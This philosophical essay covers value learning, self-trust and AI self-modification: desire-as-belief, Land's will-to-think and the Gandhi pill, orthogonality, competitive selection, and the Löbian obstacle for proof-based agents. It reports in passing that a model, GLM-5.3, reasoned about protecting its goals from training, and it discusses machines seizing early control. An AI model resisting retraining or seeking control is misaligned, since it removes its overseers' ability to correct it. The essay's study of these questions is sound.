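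Write V(A) for how desirable an agent finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1, C for the agent's credences, and Å for the claim that A is good. Lewis's target is the equation V(A) = C(Å). He assumes that it holds whatever the agent's credences are, and that a rational agent revises its credences by conditionalisation, which means adopting the credences it previously had on the supposition of what it has now learned. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that his original proof was complicated and that he published a simpler one in 1996. The simpler one also assumes that learning A does not alter how desirable A is. With V′ for desirability after the agent learns A, it runs:

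V(A) = C(Å)
V′(A) = C(Å | A)
V′(A) = V(A)
Therefore C(Å | A) = C(Å)

So whether A is good must be independent of whether A is true, whatever the agent learns, but some evidence will make them dependent. Let A be the claim that a certain forest is still standing, and Å the claim that it is good that it stands. Ines gives each a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Then a reliable friend tells her that at least one of the two claims is true. That rules out one combination and leaves the other three at one third each. Her credence in Å is now two thirds, but her credence in Å given A is still one half, so the equation no longer holds, even though all she did was learn something.

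Several philosophers have tried to answer Lewis's argument. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reject the assumption that learning A leaves A's desirability unchanged. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which measures a claim's desirability by how welcome the news of its truth would be. Once Ines is certain that the forest is standing, hearing so is no longer news, so the claim's desirability changes. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also thinks that the argument rests on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests either adopting a version of causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they bring about, or limiting Lewis's result to extremely idealised agents.

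Hájek and Pettit reply to Lewis by letting the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. Lewis's proof needs Å to be the same claim before and after the agent learns something, so it fails if Å changes with the agent's credences. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make Å the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious moral theories do treat "good" in this way. That may rescue the equation, but it doesn't help much to explain discovery. If Ines's claim about plants changes meaning whenever her opinions shift, it is hard to say she has found out that her old opinion was wrong.

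The most useful alternative is an older and simpler view from Broome (1991). *Desire, belief and expectation* holds that a rational person wants a thing as much as its expected goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. If Ines thinks sparing the forest is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, she should want it to degree 6. Bradley and Stefánsson accept a version of this, as long as the content of claims about goodness is not permanently fixed. They also refute the versions of desire as belief that allow only two levels of goodness. Ines's calculations about the old trees don't depend on the equation that Lewis attacked. Each act has a fixed score under each view about plants, and only her credences in those views change.

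She doesn't have to believe in objective values either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that "good" could mean whatever would satisfy a person's considered desires, and people can be wrong about that too.

### Evidence that one's own thinking is faulty

So far Ines has trusted herself to respond properly to evidence. Amelia had a reason not to trust herself in this way, because she might have been hypoxic. Roush discusses a similar case in which a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism, and a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The doctor should lose some confidence, but it is surprisingly hard to write down why.

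One candidate is van Fraassen's principle applied to the present, which Christensen has called self-respect. It requires that my credence in q, given that my credence in q is x, be x. The tired doctor can't break this rule if her credences obey the laws of probability and she knows what they are, even though she seems to break it by thinking that her credence is too high. If she is 0.9 confident of the diagnosis and certain that she is, then supposing that she is 0.9 confident adds nothing to what she knows, so her credence on that supposition is still 0.9.

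Roush's way out is to bring in a second kind of probability, the objective chance that a person is right when she has a given degree of confidence. If the doctor's credence is x and the chance that she is right at that level of confidence is y, her credence should become y:

P(q | P(q) = x, and the chance of q when P(q) = x is y) = y

A tired doctor who is 0.9 confident should drop to 0.6 if tired doctors with that much confidence turn out to be right 60 per cent of the time. Her original reading of the tests still matters, since the correction may be different for a doctor who starts at 0.7. A doctor who learns that she is habitually underconfident should instead become more confident.

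If she worked out the 60 per cent herself that night, tiredness may have made that figure wrong too. She could estimate how well tired doctors judge their own reliability, but that estimate would need the same check, and so would the next. In practice, she can ask a colleague who has slept, but the colleague, like Amelia's friend on the ground, can't help an agent that doubts all of its reasoning. Roush remarks that perhaps it was never reasonable to expect that we could doubt everything at once.

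An agent can also doubt its rules for handling self-doubt. Christensen, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, describes Alma, who thinks that people should move towards the opinions of equally able thinkers who disagree with them. She is 0.9 confident that the mind is physical, but drops to 0.5 after meeting Bento, who is her equal and denies it. Bento then says that he also rejects her rule about disagreement. Applying the rule to itself, she should lower her confidence in it, say to 0.5. If the rule is right, her credence about the mind should be 0.5, and if Bento is right about disagreement, it should have stayed at 0.9. Averaging the two gives 0.7, yet her rule still requires 0.5. Critics conclude that such rules are self-defeating.

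Christensen replies that Alma can follow her rule without contradiction. She will merely hold an opinion that she half suspects is irrational, and he thinks that can sometimes be reasonable. His best example is Chen, who has strong evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people get logic problems wrong 90 per cent of the time. When an argument seems invalid to her, she should conclude that it is probably valid. But if it is valid, a clear-headed reasoner with the same evidence would have seen that, allowed for the drug and concluded that it was probably invalid. So Chen has to think her conclusion is probably irrational and also probably true. Irrational beliefs are usually less accurate, which is a good reason to avoid them, but that reason doesn't apply to her conclusion.

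This is a fair defence of modest rules, but it depends on Chen having a figure for how often the drug misleads people. Alma has no comparable figure for how often philosophers who agree with her are right about disagreement.

### Following evidence without being sure what it supports

An agent may also have good evidence and be unsure what it supports. In *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) imagines three engineers with the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois is 0.5 confident that it is, Hiedi is 0.9 confident, and Mil, who thinks either of them might be right, is 0.7 confident. Suppose Mil then learns that the evidence supported exactly 0.7. Van Fraassen's principle would keep her at 0.7, but Dorst thinks she should drop to 0.6. She had been inclined to worry about the plane's controls and had raised her credence only out of respect for Hiedi, who she now knows was wrong. Dorst uses a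 theorem by Dov Samet to show that the principle rules out rational uncertainty about what one's evidence supports.

Dorst replaces it with a weaker principle called Trust. Given that the evidence makes a claim at least *t* likely, one should be at least *t* confident of the claim:

P(p | the evidence makes p at least *t* likely) ≥ *t*

The full version requires this to hold under any further supposition too. Suppose Mil thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the evidence supports a credence of 0.5, a 0.4 chance that it supports 0.7 and a 0.4 chance that it supports 0.9. If she learned which it supports, her credence would be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9 respectively. Given only that the evidence supports at least 0.7, her credence should be (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.75. That satisfies Trust, although she fails van Fraassen's stricter test.

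Trust still excludes cases in which following the evidence would be a mistake. Dorst describes a clock with one hand and no markings. Suppose a glimpse of the hand at 2 should leave you equally confident in 1, 2 and 3, and likewise for every other position. Then whenever the hand is at an even number, your evidence makes it two-thirds likely that the number is odd, and vice versa. You would know in advance that your evidence would mislead you about whether the number was odd or even, and anyone who bet on the likelier option would lose every time. Dorst argues that this cannot be the right description of the evidence, though a rival principle proposed by Adam Elga permits it.

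Trust picks out the conditions under which evidence has value in the sense of Good's theorem, as Dorst shows, so Mil can doubt that she is perfectly rational and still expect to decide better by following her evidence. This is the most encouraging result for an agent unsure whether its reasoning is reliable, because the agent doesn't have to certify that reasoning first. But the result takes the agent's basic standards for weighing evidence as given, and self-modification can alter those standards. Logicians have found related limits on self-trust inside formal systems.

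### What counts as evidence about values

Most of this mathematics applies to values if the agent treats views about value as possible states of the world. But the agent must already want to get its values right. Ines wants to protect whatever matters throughout her year of study, and only her belief about plants changes, so her concern for plants is a derived preference. Bostrom's paperclip machine could become 0.9 confident that plants matter and keep making paperclips. Engineers could build a machine that cares from the start about whatever matters, but they would have to tell it what counts as evidence.

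Correcting for one's own errors is also much harder. The tired doctor can compare her diagnoses with what her patients turned out to have, and learn how often she is right when she feels sure. Nobody can do this for Ines's judgments about plants. She can look for signs of bad reasoning, such as a verdict that depends on the order in which she read the arguments, or on whether a timber company is paying her. Passing those checks gives her some reason to trust her judgments, but much less than a record of being right would, since the gang member might pass them all too.

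Finally, the agent has to decide how strongly each experience bears on the question. Suppose Ines spends a night among very old trees and feels awe. She thinks she had a 0.8 chance of feeling this if plants matter and a 0.4 chance if they don't, so her credence should rise from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. A colleague who feels the same awe, but thinks it equally likely either way, should stay at 0.5. Both have updated correctly, given the chances they assigned. If they disagreed about a barometer, they could settle it by counting how often it fell before rain and before sunshine. They can count how many people feel awe among old trees, but they can't repeat the count in a world where plants are known not to matter.

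## Whether to trust intelligence above every particular value

Ines and her colleague disagree about what their awe among the old trees is evidence of, and neither can run the experiment that would settle it. A much more intelligent mind might see something they have both missed. The philosopher Nick Land thinks people should let intelligence grow and accept the values it arrives at, instead of trying to decide in advance which values it will serve.

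Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He later became known for accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological and economic change, and for his part in neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy. On his blog in the 2010s he argued for what he calls the will-to-think, the wish to become more intelligent even if this may change one's values unpredictably.

Land thinks the story of Gandhi and the murder pill makes the problem too easy, because Gandhi knows beforehand what that pill would do to him. In Land's version, the pill would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence. It might also change his values, even radically, and only someone who had taken it could think the change through. Land doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

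1. Gandhi can't assess the new values before he takes the pill, because he would need the intelligence it provides.
2. He therefore has to choose between trusting greater intelligence and protecting his present values.
3. Nobody has a more trustworthy guide to doing the right thing than intelligence.
4. Someone who refuses the pill contradicts himself, because he has to think in order to decide, and so he already relies on thought.
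5. Minds that refuse to become more intelligent will lose to minds that accept.
6. So Gandhi should take the pill, and no particular value should take priority over the growth of intelligence.

If trusting intelligence above every particular value worked, it would answer both which standard to use for changing values and whether the agent's reasoning about the change is reliable. The more intelligent mind would choose the values and would also be the better judge of its own reasoning.

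### Using reason to judge reason

The claim that refusal contradicts itself contains an important point. Suppose a sceptic says that people shouldn't rely on reason, because it evolved to help them survive and not to find the truth. He is reasoning from premises about evolution, and he expects his listeners to follow. If they accept his conclusion, they can no longer rely on the argument that led them to it. He could reject reason without giving an argument, but then he couldn't explain why anyone should agree with him.

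Using reason to defend reason involves what philosophers call epistemic circularity, which Alston described. A man defending his eyesight has the same problem if he lists a hundred occasions on which he seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, and concludes that his eyesight is good. His conclusion isn't one of his premises, but he checked for the cups by looking. Alston pointed out that a fortune-teller could defend her crystal ball in the same way, by asking it how often it had been right. He argued on practical grounds that it is reasonable for people to keep their established ways of forming beliefs unless these lead to serious conflicts, because switching to other ways wouldn't escape the circle.

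Foley accepted the circle too, and concluded that all inquiry involves some trust in oneself. He added that this commits people to some trust in others, because others' faculties and circumstances are broadly like their own. Keith Lehrer, who wrote a book on self-trust in the 1990s, compared a person's trust in their judgment to the keystone of an arch, which supports the other stones and rests on them. Similarly, a person's trust in their judgment supports their beliefs about their education and past mistakes, and those beliefs give them grounds for the trust.

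Yudkowsky reached a similar position in a 2008 essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asked why anyone should trust Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and saw no way to answer without using his best reasoning, including Occam's razor. He thought this circular reasoning was still worthwhile, because people who examine their own reasoning with all of their intelligence may find something wrong with it. But he also imagined minds that expect past patterns to stop. These minds would defend their rule, which has never worked, by citing its past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time.

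These philosophers give good reasons for relying on the reasoning one already has, but Land's argument requires Gandhi to rely on reasoning he doesn't have yet. A man with poor eyesight can read a surgeon's record, see that one operation in ten goes badly, and decide not to have his eyes improved. He doesn't contradict himself by using his eyes to reach that decision. Likewise, Gandhi can use his present intelligence to decide that the pill is too risky.

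Some of the arguments for self-trust count against the pill. Alston's argument favours established ways of forming beliefs over untried ones. Foley's gives Gandhi a reason to trust his neighbours and the man he will be next year because they resemble him, so it gives him less reason to trust the enhanced mind the less that mind resembles him. Lehrer applied self-trust to preferences as well as beliefs. If he was right to, anyone who deliberates already trusts some of their own judgments about what is worth wanting. Land then can't use the fact that we deliberate to support trust in thought while ignoring the support it gives to those judgments.

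Land also says that anyone who agrees to think about whether to obey the will-to-think has already decided to obey it. That may be true of thinking, but it isn't true of taking the pill, because Gandhi could think about the pill for the rest of his life and never take it.

### A guide or a standard

"Trusting intelligence" can mean treating it as a guide to what matters or as the standard that determines what matters. A thermometer is a guide, since its reading doesn't determine the temperature of the room and can be wrong. If intelligence is also a guide, Gandhi has to ask how likely the pill is to bring him closer to the truth. If intelligence is the standard, the pill can't fail, because a more intelligent Gandhi is better by definition. But Land would then have to explain why anyone should adopt that standard, and the usefulness of intelligence as a guide to something else doesn't explain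 this.

Suppose Gandhi expects his present course to be worth 60. If better thinking tracks what matters, taking the pill will be worth 100, and if it doesn't, taking the pill will be worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that it does:

Refuse: 60
Take the pill: *p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 100*p*

He should take it only if *p* is above 0.6. Even if intelligence is the most trustworthy guide available, it may not be trustworthy enough. The best forecaster in town might be right about next month's weather only half the time, and it would be foolish to bet a house on her forecast.

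The chance of success Gandhi needs before taking the pill depends on what he stands to gain and lose. If S is the value of staying as he is, G the value of the pill when it works and B its value when it doesn't, then *p*, the probability that it works, must be above (S − B) / (G − B).

| Present course | Pill, if better thinking tracks what matters | Pill, if it doesn't | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
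| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 100 | −100 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.06 |

Someone has more reason to gamble if he has a low opinion of his present values, and less if he fears what a brilliant mind with bad values could do. Someone who shares Land's enthusiasm might say that a far greater intelligence could achieve things worth 1,000, and that even a small chance of this would justify taking the pill. But he would also have to believe that the possible harm was not equally large.

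Gandhi chose all these numbers before taking the pill, using his present idea of what would be good. If he let his enhanced self do the scoring, that self might give 100 to whatever it had come to want, and the pill would look like a success in every case. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues makes this mistake. So the argument needs some present standard, even if it is only a vague wish to do whatever is right. Ines has that wish, which is why better thinking appeals to her. The paperclip machine doesn't have it, and would judge the pill by how many paperclips would result.

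It is hard to say what *p* should be. Some of Land's defenders point out that curiosity seems to grow with intelligence, from mosquitoes through rats and chimpanzees to people. This is some evidence that more intelligent animals want different things, but poor evidence that they want better things, since humans made the ranking and put themselves at the top. Evolution also shaped all these brains for survival and reproduction, so the trend might not continue in a machine built for another purpose.

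Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a better argument for thinking more. A rabbit has no view about how to arrange the stars, and its values wouldn't help anyone who had to arrange them. People are in much the same position on questions their concepts don't cover, such as what would be good for minds quite unlike theirs. They have to think before they have any preference to protect. This seems right, but it is a stronger reason for filling gaps in one's values than for replacing values one already has, such as Gandhi's opposition to murder.

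### Other ways to become wiser

Land describes Gandhi's choice as Boolean, meaning it has only two possible answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about ethics and decision theory, objects that Gandhi has many other options. He could look for ways of becoming more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first work on metaethics, the study of what values are and whether they can be correct, to get a clearer idea of what subverting his values would mean. Or he could try to find out which methods of thinking lead to true philosophical conclusions before applying them to his values.

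These options can be better than either of Land's. Suppose Gandhi puts *p* at 0.5, so that the pill is worth 50 and he should refuse it. Now suppose that a year of study would cost him 5 points, and that its verdict on the pill would be right 80 per cent of the time. Half the time the verdict will be favourable, *p* will rise to 0.8 and the pill will be worth 80. Otherwise he will keep his 60:

Study first: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 65

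Study is worth more than either refusing the pill outright or taking it at once. The figure of 80 per cent is hard to establish, because nobody has a record of correct answers in metaethics against which to check a method. Still, the example shows that a person can refuse the pill now and remain open to taking it later.

Taylor replied to Wei Dai that the pill was never realistic and that Land's point doesn't depend on it. She said that thinking hard about metaethics will in practice change a person's values, so anyone who does so has accepted the kind of risk the pill carries. Wei Dai wasn't convinced, because some people study metaethics, decide that no values are objectively correct, and keep the ones they have. He thinks they are overconfident, but he doesn't think anybody knows that correct thinking would have changed their values.

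Taylor seems right that Gandhi can't think seriously about his values and also guarantee that they will survive. But the slower methods have advantages that Land removed from his example. A person who changes his mind over ten years of argument can say what persuaded him at each point. He can test his reasons on people who disagree and go back if he finds a mistake. The gang recruit's story shows that gradual change isn't always safe, but it did give his sister time to object. Gandhi could accept that thinking will change him and still refuse a pill whose effects nobody can examine until he has swallowed it.

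### Intelligence as a tool and as an end

Another reason Land refuses to treat intelligence as a mere tool is that he thinks it has aims of its own. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* also gives a strong form, which adds that creating an agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself. To support this, he imagines an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could presumably make the same plans.

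In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes Land's reply that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". Omohundro drives are aims, such as self-preservation, that help with almost any goal. According to Land, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Parents' love for their children, for example, presumably spread because it helped their genes survive. Intelligence improves every other means, so Land expects it to become the highest end.

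This history could be correct without supporting Land's conclusion. A mother who loves her child for the child's own sake doesn't need to change her mind when she learns how evolution produced that love. If means often turn into ends, friendship and music may have become ends in the same way curiosity did, and his account of their origins gives no reason to rank curiosity above them.

Land also argues that a mind can't think unless it wants to. But it may want to think only because thinking helps it achieve something else. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could spend billions of years improving itself and gathering materials, and start making paperclips only once further improvement would no longer help it make more. Until then, an observer might not be able to tell it from a machine that valued thinking for its own sake.

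Taylor takes a middle position, which she called the obliqueness thesis in 2024, extending a geometrical metaphor. If intelligence and values are orthogonal, like lines at right angles, either can change without the other. Land prefers a diagonal, on which more intelligence leads towards one particular set of values. Taylor thinks that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same ones. She doesn't think agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

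She gives several arguments. A simple agent lacks the computing power to keep its preferences consistent across a complicated world. As it becomes more capable, it will tend to change what it wants by removing the inconsistencies, since other agents can exploit them. A better theory of the world may not include the things an agent used to value, as in de Blanc's ontological crises, and Taylor doubts that the agent's values can be translated into the new theory without distortion. People who think for longer about ethics notice similarities between cases they had judged differently, and revise some of those judgments.

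Another of her arguments starts from the fact that an agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose one forester thinks a storm and calm weather are equally likely. A second thinks the chance of a storm is two in three, but cares only half as much about whatever happens in a storm. If U(storm) and U(calm) are the first forester's scores for the results of a plan, the two of them value the plan as follows:

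First forester: 1/2 × U(storm) + 1/2 × U(calm)
Second forester: 2/3 × 1/2 × U(storm) + 1/3 × U(calm) = 1/3 × U(storm) + 1/3 × U(calm)

The second total is always two thirds of the first, so the foresters will rank every plan in the same order. Taylor concludes that if intelligence changes beliefs, it is hard to maintain that it leaves values unchanged. She considers this argument weaker than her one about consistency, and it does have a gap, because two foresters may act alike and still differ internally, and engineers could store a machine's utility function separately from its forecasts. Taylor answers that simple designs of this kind tend to break down when they become very capable, because some process within the machine develops its own aims and takes over.

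Obliqueness seems to describe people fairly well, since their values do shift as they learn. Nobody knows how far it applies to machines. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees apart, which would put her close to Land, but she says she isn't sure what the number would measure. She has also said she would take Land's pill.

Obliqueness doesn't give Gandhi a reason to join her, because it is a claim about how values change, and a value can change for the worse. Wei Dai made a related point in reply to Taylor, that as long as advanced machines don't all end up with the same values, it still matters a great deal which ones they have.

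### What competition can settle

Land's remaining premise is that those who refuse greater intelligence will lose. Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous contributor to the LessWrong forum, defended a more careful version in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026). Lumpenspace grants that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that a brilliant paperclip-maker is logically possible, but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce one.

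On this account, a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. The paperclip machine has to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, keep treating the goal as final after learning that it was an accident of training, and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that simply pursues greater capability has to do none of this, so over time such rivals should win.

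How much this matters depends on the size of the burden and how long the two compete. Suppose the rival grows by 10 per cent a year and the paperclip machine, which spends some effort on its goal, grows by 9.9 per cent. The rival will be about 1.1 times as large after a century and about 2.5 times as large after a thousand years. This assumes that the burden grows in step with the machine. It might instead stay roughly fixed, since one definition of a paperclip will do for a factory of any size, and then it would soon be too small to matter.

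lumpenspace thinks the best objection is that a machine with a stupid goal need win only once. It could gain control early and prevent any rival from appearing. The essay's answer is that such a machine could never stop thinking, because it would have to watch for new threats and keep control of its own descendants. But it could do all that thinking for the sake of paperclips.

A reader of the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very clever. The reader suggested that huge numbers of simple agents might beat a few very intelligent ones in an environment where small programs can very easily copy themselves and their competitors' useful tricks. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This answers the point about ants well but doesn't address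 the programs. If a swarm of simple programs did win, anyone who treats victory as proof of being right would have to conclude that the swarm had been right.

The essay also lists findings that would count against its thesis, such as self-modifying systems protecting the goals they inherit and not drifting towards seeking general capability. GLM-5.3 provides slight evidence of this because it occasionally reasoned about protecting its goals from training, though it was not modifying itself.

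Even a correct forecast would not show that the winners had better values. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani makes this objection at length in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), where he writes that the power to out-compete "is not a justification."

Negarestani adds that a trait can be common among winners without having made them win. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls will reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Intelligent agents might likewise win a contest because they began it with more money or better weapons. Even if they won because of their intelligence, that would not make intelligence the highest value.

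Land also defends his conclusion by arguing that we really want superior intelligence, since we need it to get everything else we want. He calls it Pythia, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen rather than writing. This reply is decisive, because even if people could get nothing they wanted without superior intelligence, they would still want it for the sake of those other things.

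Much of Negarestani's essay attacks Land's style and politics, which has no bearing on the pill, but he also proposes that any intelligence with authority over people must remain open to challenge and correction by them. Chatonsky, in *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, reads Negarestani as contrasting an inhuman force outside people with one within them that makes rational debate possible. Negarestani doesn't demand that everything be clear in advance, so Gandhi might be allowed to take his pill if others could question him afterwards. The proposal could go wrong if people can't follow a sound argument, or if they share a bad value and "correct" someone who has rightly given it up.

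Competition can still give Gandhi a reason to take the pill. Suppose he learns that if he refuses, a crueller man will take it and undo much of his work. Refusing is then worth perhaps 30 instead of 60, and the chance he needs falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This reason comes from his present values, since he minds what the crueller man would do. He could also respond by seeking an agreement that nobody will take the pill. Land thinks such restraint can't last. He may be right, but an agreement can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail.

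### A will-to-think that allows refusal

Land is right that no value should be exempt from thought. Gandhi can examine even his opposition to murder, and he can't rule out that better thinking would refine it. But it doesn't follow that intelligence matters more than the values we use it to examine. Citizens who can amend any article of their constitution may still care more about the freedoms in those articles than about the amendment procedure.

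A coherent will-to-think would therefore be conditional. An agent that wants to do what is right but is unsure what that is has a strong reason to want to think better. It should accept an increase in intelligence when it currently judges the increase likely enough to bring it closer to what it is looking for, given what it could lose. It should also prefer increases it can take in stages and reverse. Gandhi might reasonably answer differently if he could take a tenth of the pill and watch the effects with his friends for a year before taking any more.

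This version gives no such reason to an agent that, like the paperclip machine, isn't looking for anything beyond its present goal.

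## Why a proof-based agent cannot vouch for its own reasoning

The paperclip machine has to decide whether a rewritten version of itself would reason well, even though it isn't looking for better values. The forest program would be in the same position if the engineer offered a rewrite that changed only its reasoning and left its concern for birds alone. Both versions would have the same goals, so the question of the standard would not arise. The program would still have to judge whether the new reasoning was reliable, because a mistake in it could kill the birds.

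A cautious program might require a proof, as rigorous as one in arithmetic, that a rewrite is safe. Yudkowsky explains the appeal of such proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a 2013 paper he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. Suppose each rewrite has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the program's goal, independently of the others. The chance that the goal survives is 99 per cent after ten rewrites but only 37 per cent after 1,000. Tests may never make the risk of each rewrite small enough, but a proof from true axioms adds no separate risk at each step.

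Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that tile, meaning that each approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on. They found that an agent relying on proof in the most straightforward way can't approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

### What a formal system can prove about itself

A formal system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about the whole numbers. A computer can check any proof in it without any information about what the symbols mean.

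A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A system can be consistent without being sound, just as a witness can tell a false story without contradicting himself. An inconsistent system is useless because, under the usual rules of logic, a contradiction implies every statement.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel coded strings of symbols as numbers. A proof is a string of symbols, so the claim that a certain proof exists can be expressed as a claim about numbers. For a formal system T, □φ means "T proves φ". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then T can't prove its own consistency.

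Löb proved a more general result in 1955. One might expect T to prove, for any statement φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem is that T can do this only for statements it already proves:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The proof relies on three facts about provability:

(a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
(b) T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ.
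(c) T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses Gödel's method of constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". If T proves □φ → φ, it can also prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b)
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by (b)
4. □L → □□L, by (c)
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4
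6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that □φ → φ
7. L, from line 6 by the construction of L
8. □L, from line 7 by (a)
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8

The argument is the same whatever φ is about. If T could prove "if T proves that the dam will hold, then the dam will hold", it could also prove that the dam will hold, without using any facts about the dam.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the false statement 0 = 1. The claim that T is consistent amounts to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved that, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

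Neither theorem shows that T is unreliable. A proof within T that T is consistent would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, just as the dishonest man in Reid's example would call himself honest.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referring sentences like L. These logics satisfy versions of (a), (b) and (c) and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs never contradict one another. Many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use them. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

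### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent acts only when it has proved that the act would serve its goal. Suppose the forest program, A, has the goal of preventing the forest's destruction, and let Safe(b) mean that action b won't destroy it. A takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Now A considers building B, a faster program with the same goal and the same rule. It has to prove that building B is safe, and the natural argument is this:

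1. B takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of Safe(b).
2. So if B takes b, then □Safe(b).
3. For every action b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So B takes only safe actions.
5. So building B is safe.

A can establish the first two lines by reading B's code. Line 3 is the claim that whatever T proves about safety is true, and A has to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 3 for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. If T proved line 3 for burning down the forest, for example, it would also prove that burning down the forest is safe. So if T is sound, A can't complete the argument, even though B would in fact be safe.

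The engineer who built A probably relied on the same argument. She believed that T was sound, saw that A would act only on proofs in T, and concluded that A was safe. She did not have to prove T's soundness inside T, but A would have to, so it can't use her argument for B.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in a more practical agent design. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, looks for something better. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent must prove that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback. If T proved the general principle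 needed for this, Löb's theorem would imply that every possible action was at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy. The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is useful.

An agent can't avoid this problem by refusing all rewrites, because the same program running tomorrow also counts as a successor. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, points out that most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, since they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

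Such an agent can't rely on its past self either. Suppose A proves a difficult theorem, runs out of memory and writes the theorem in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that T proves the theorem. It can't infer from this that the theorem is true, so it has to find the proof again.

### Why the agent can't check everything in advance

A could avoid line 3 by working out everything B might do and proving each action safe, but A would then have to do all of B's thinking before B existed, and would have little reason to build B. If B has 20 on/off sensors, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible readings and more than a trillion possible pairs of consecutive readings. A would need a proof for B's response to each one.

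MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls the general point the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. In theories of tiling agents, this means A may prove claims about every action B might take, as in line 3, but its proof must not depend on listing the particular actions.

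People can reason about a system without predicting its individual actions. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe its moves were selected to win. Standard models of expected utility don't capture this kind of reasoning, because they usually require an agent to work out what it would do in every later situation before it can evaluate its present choice. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to formal proof, which lets an agent establish a general property of a program without running it on every case.

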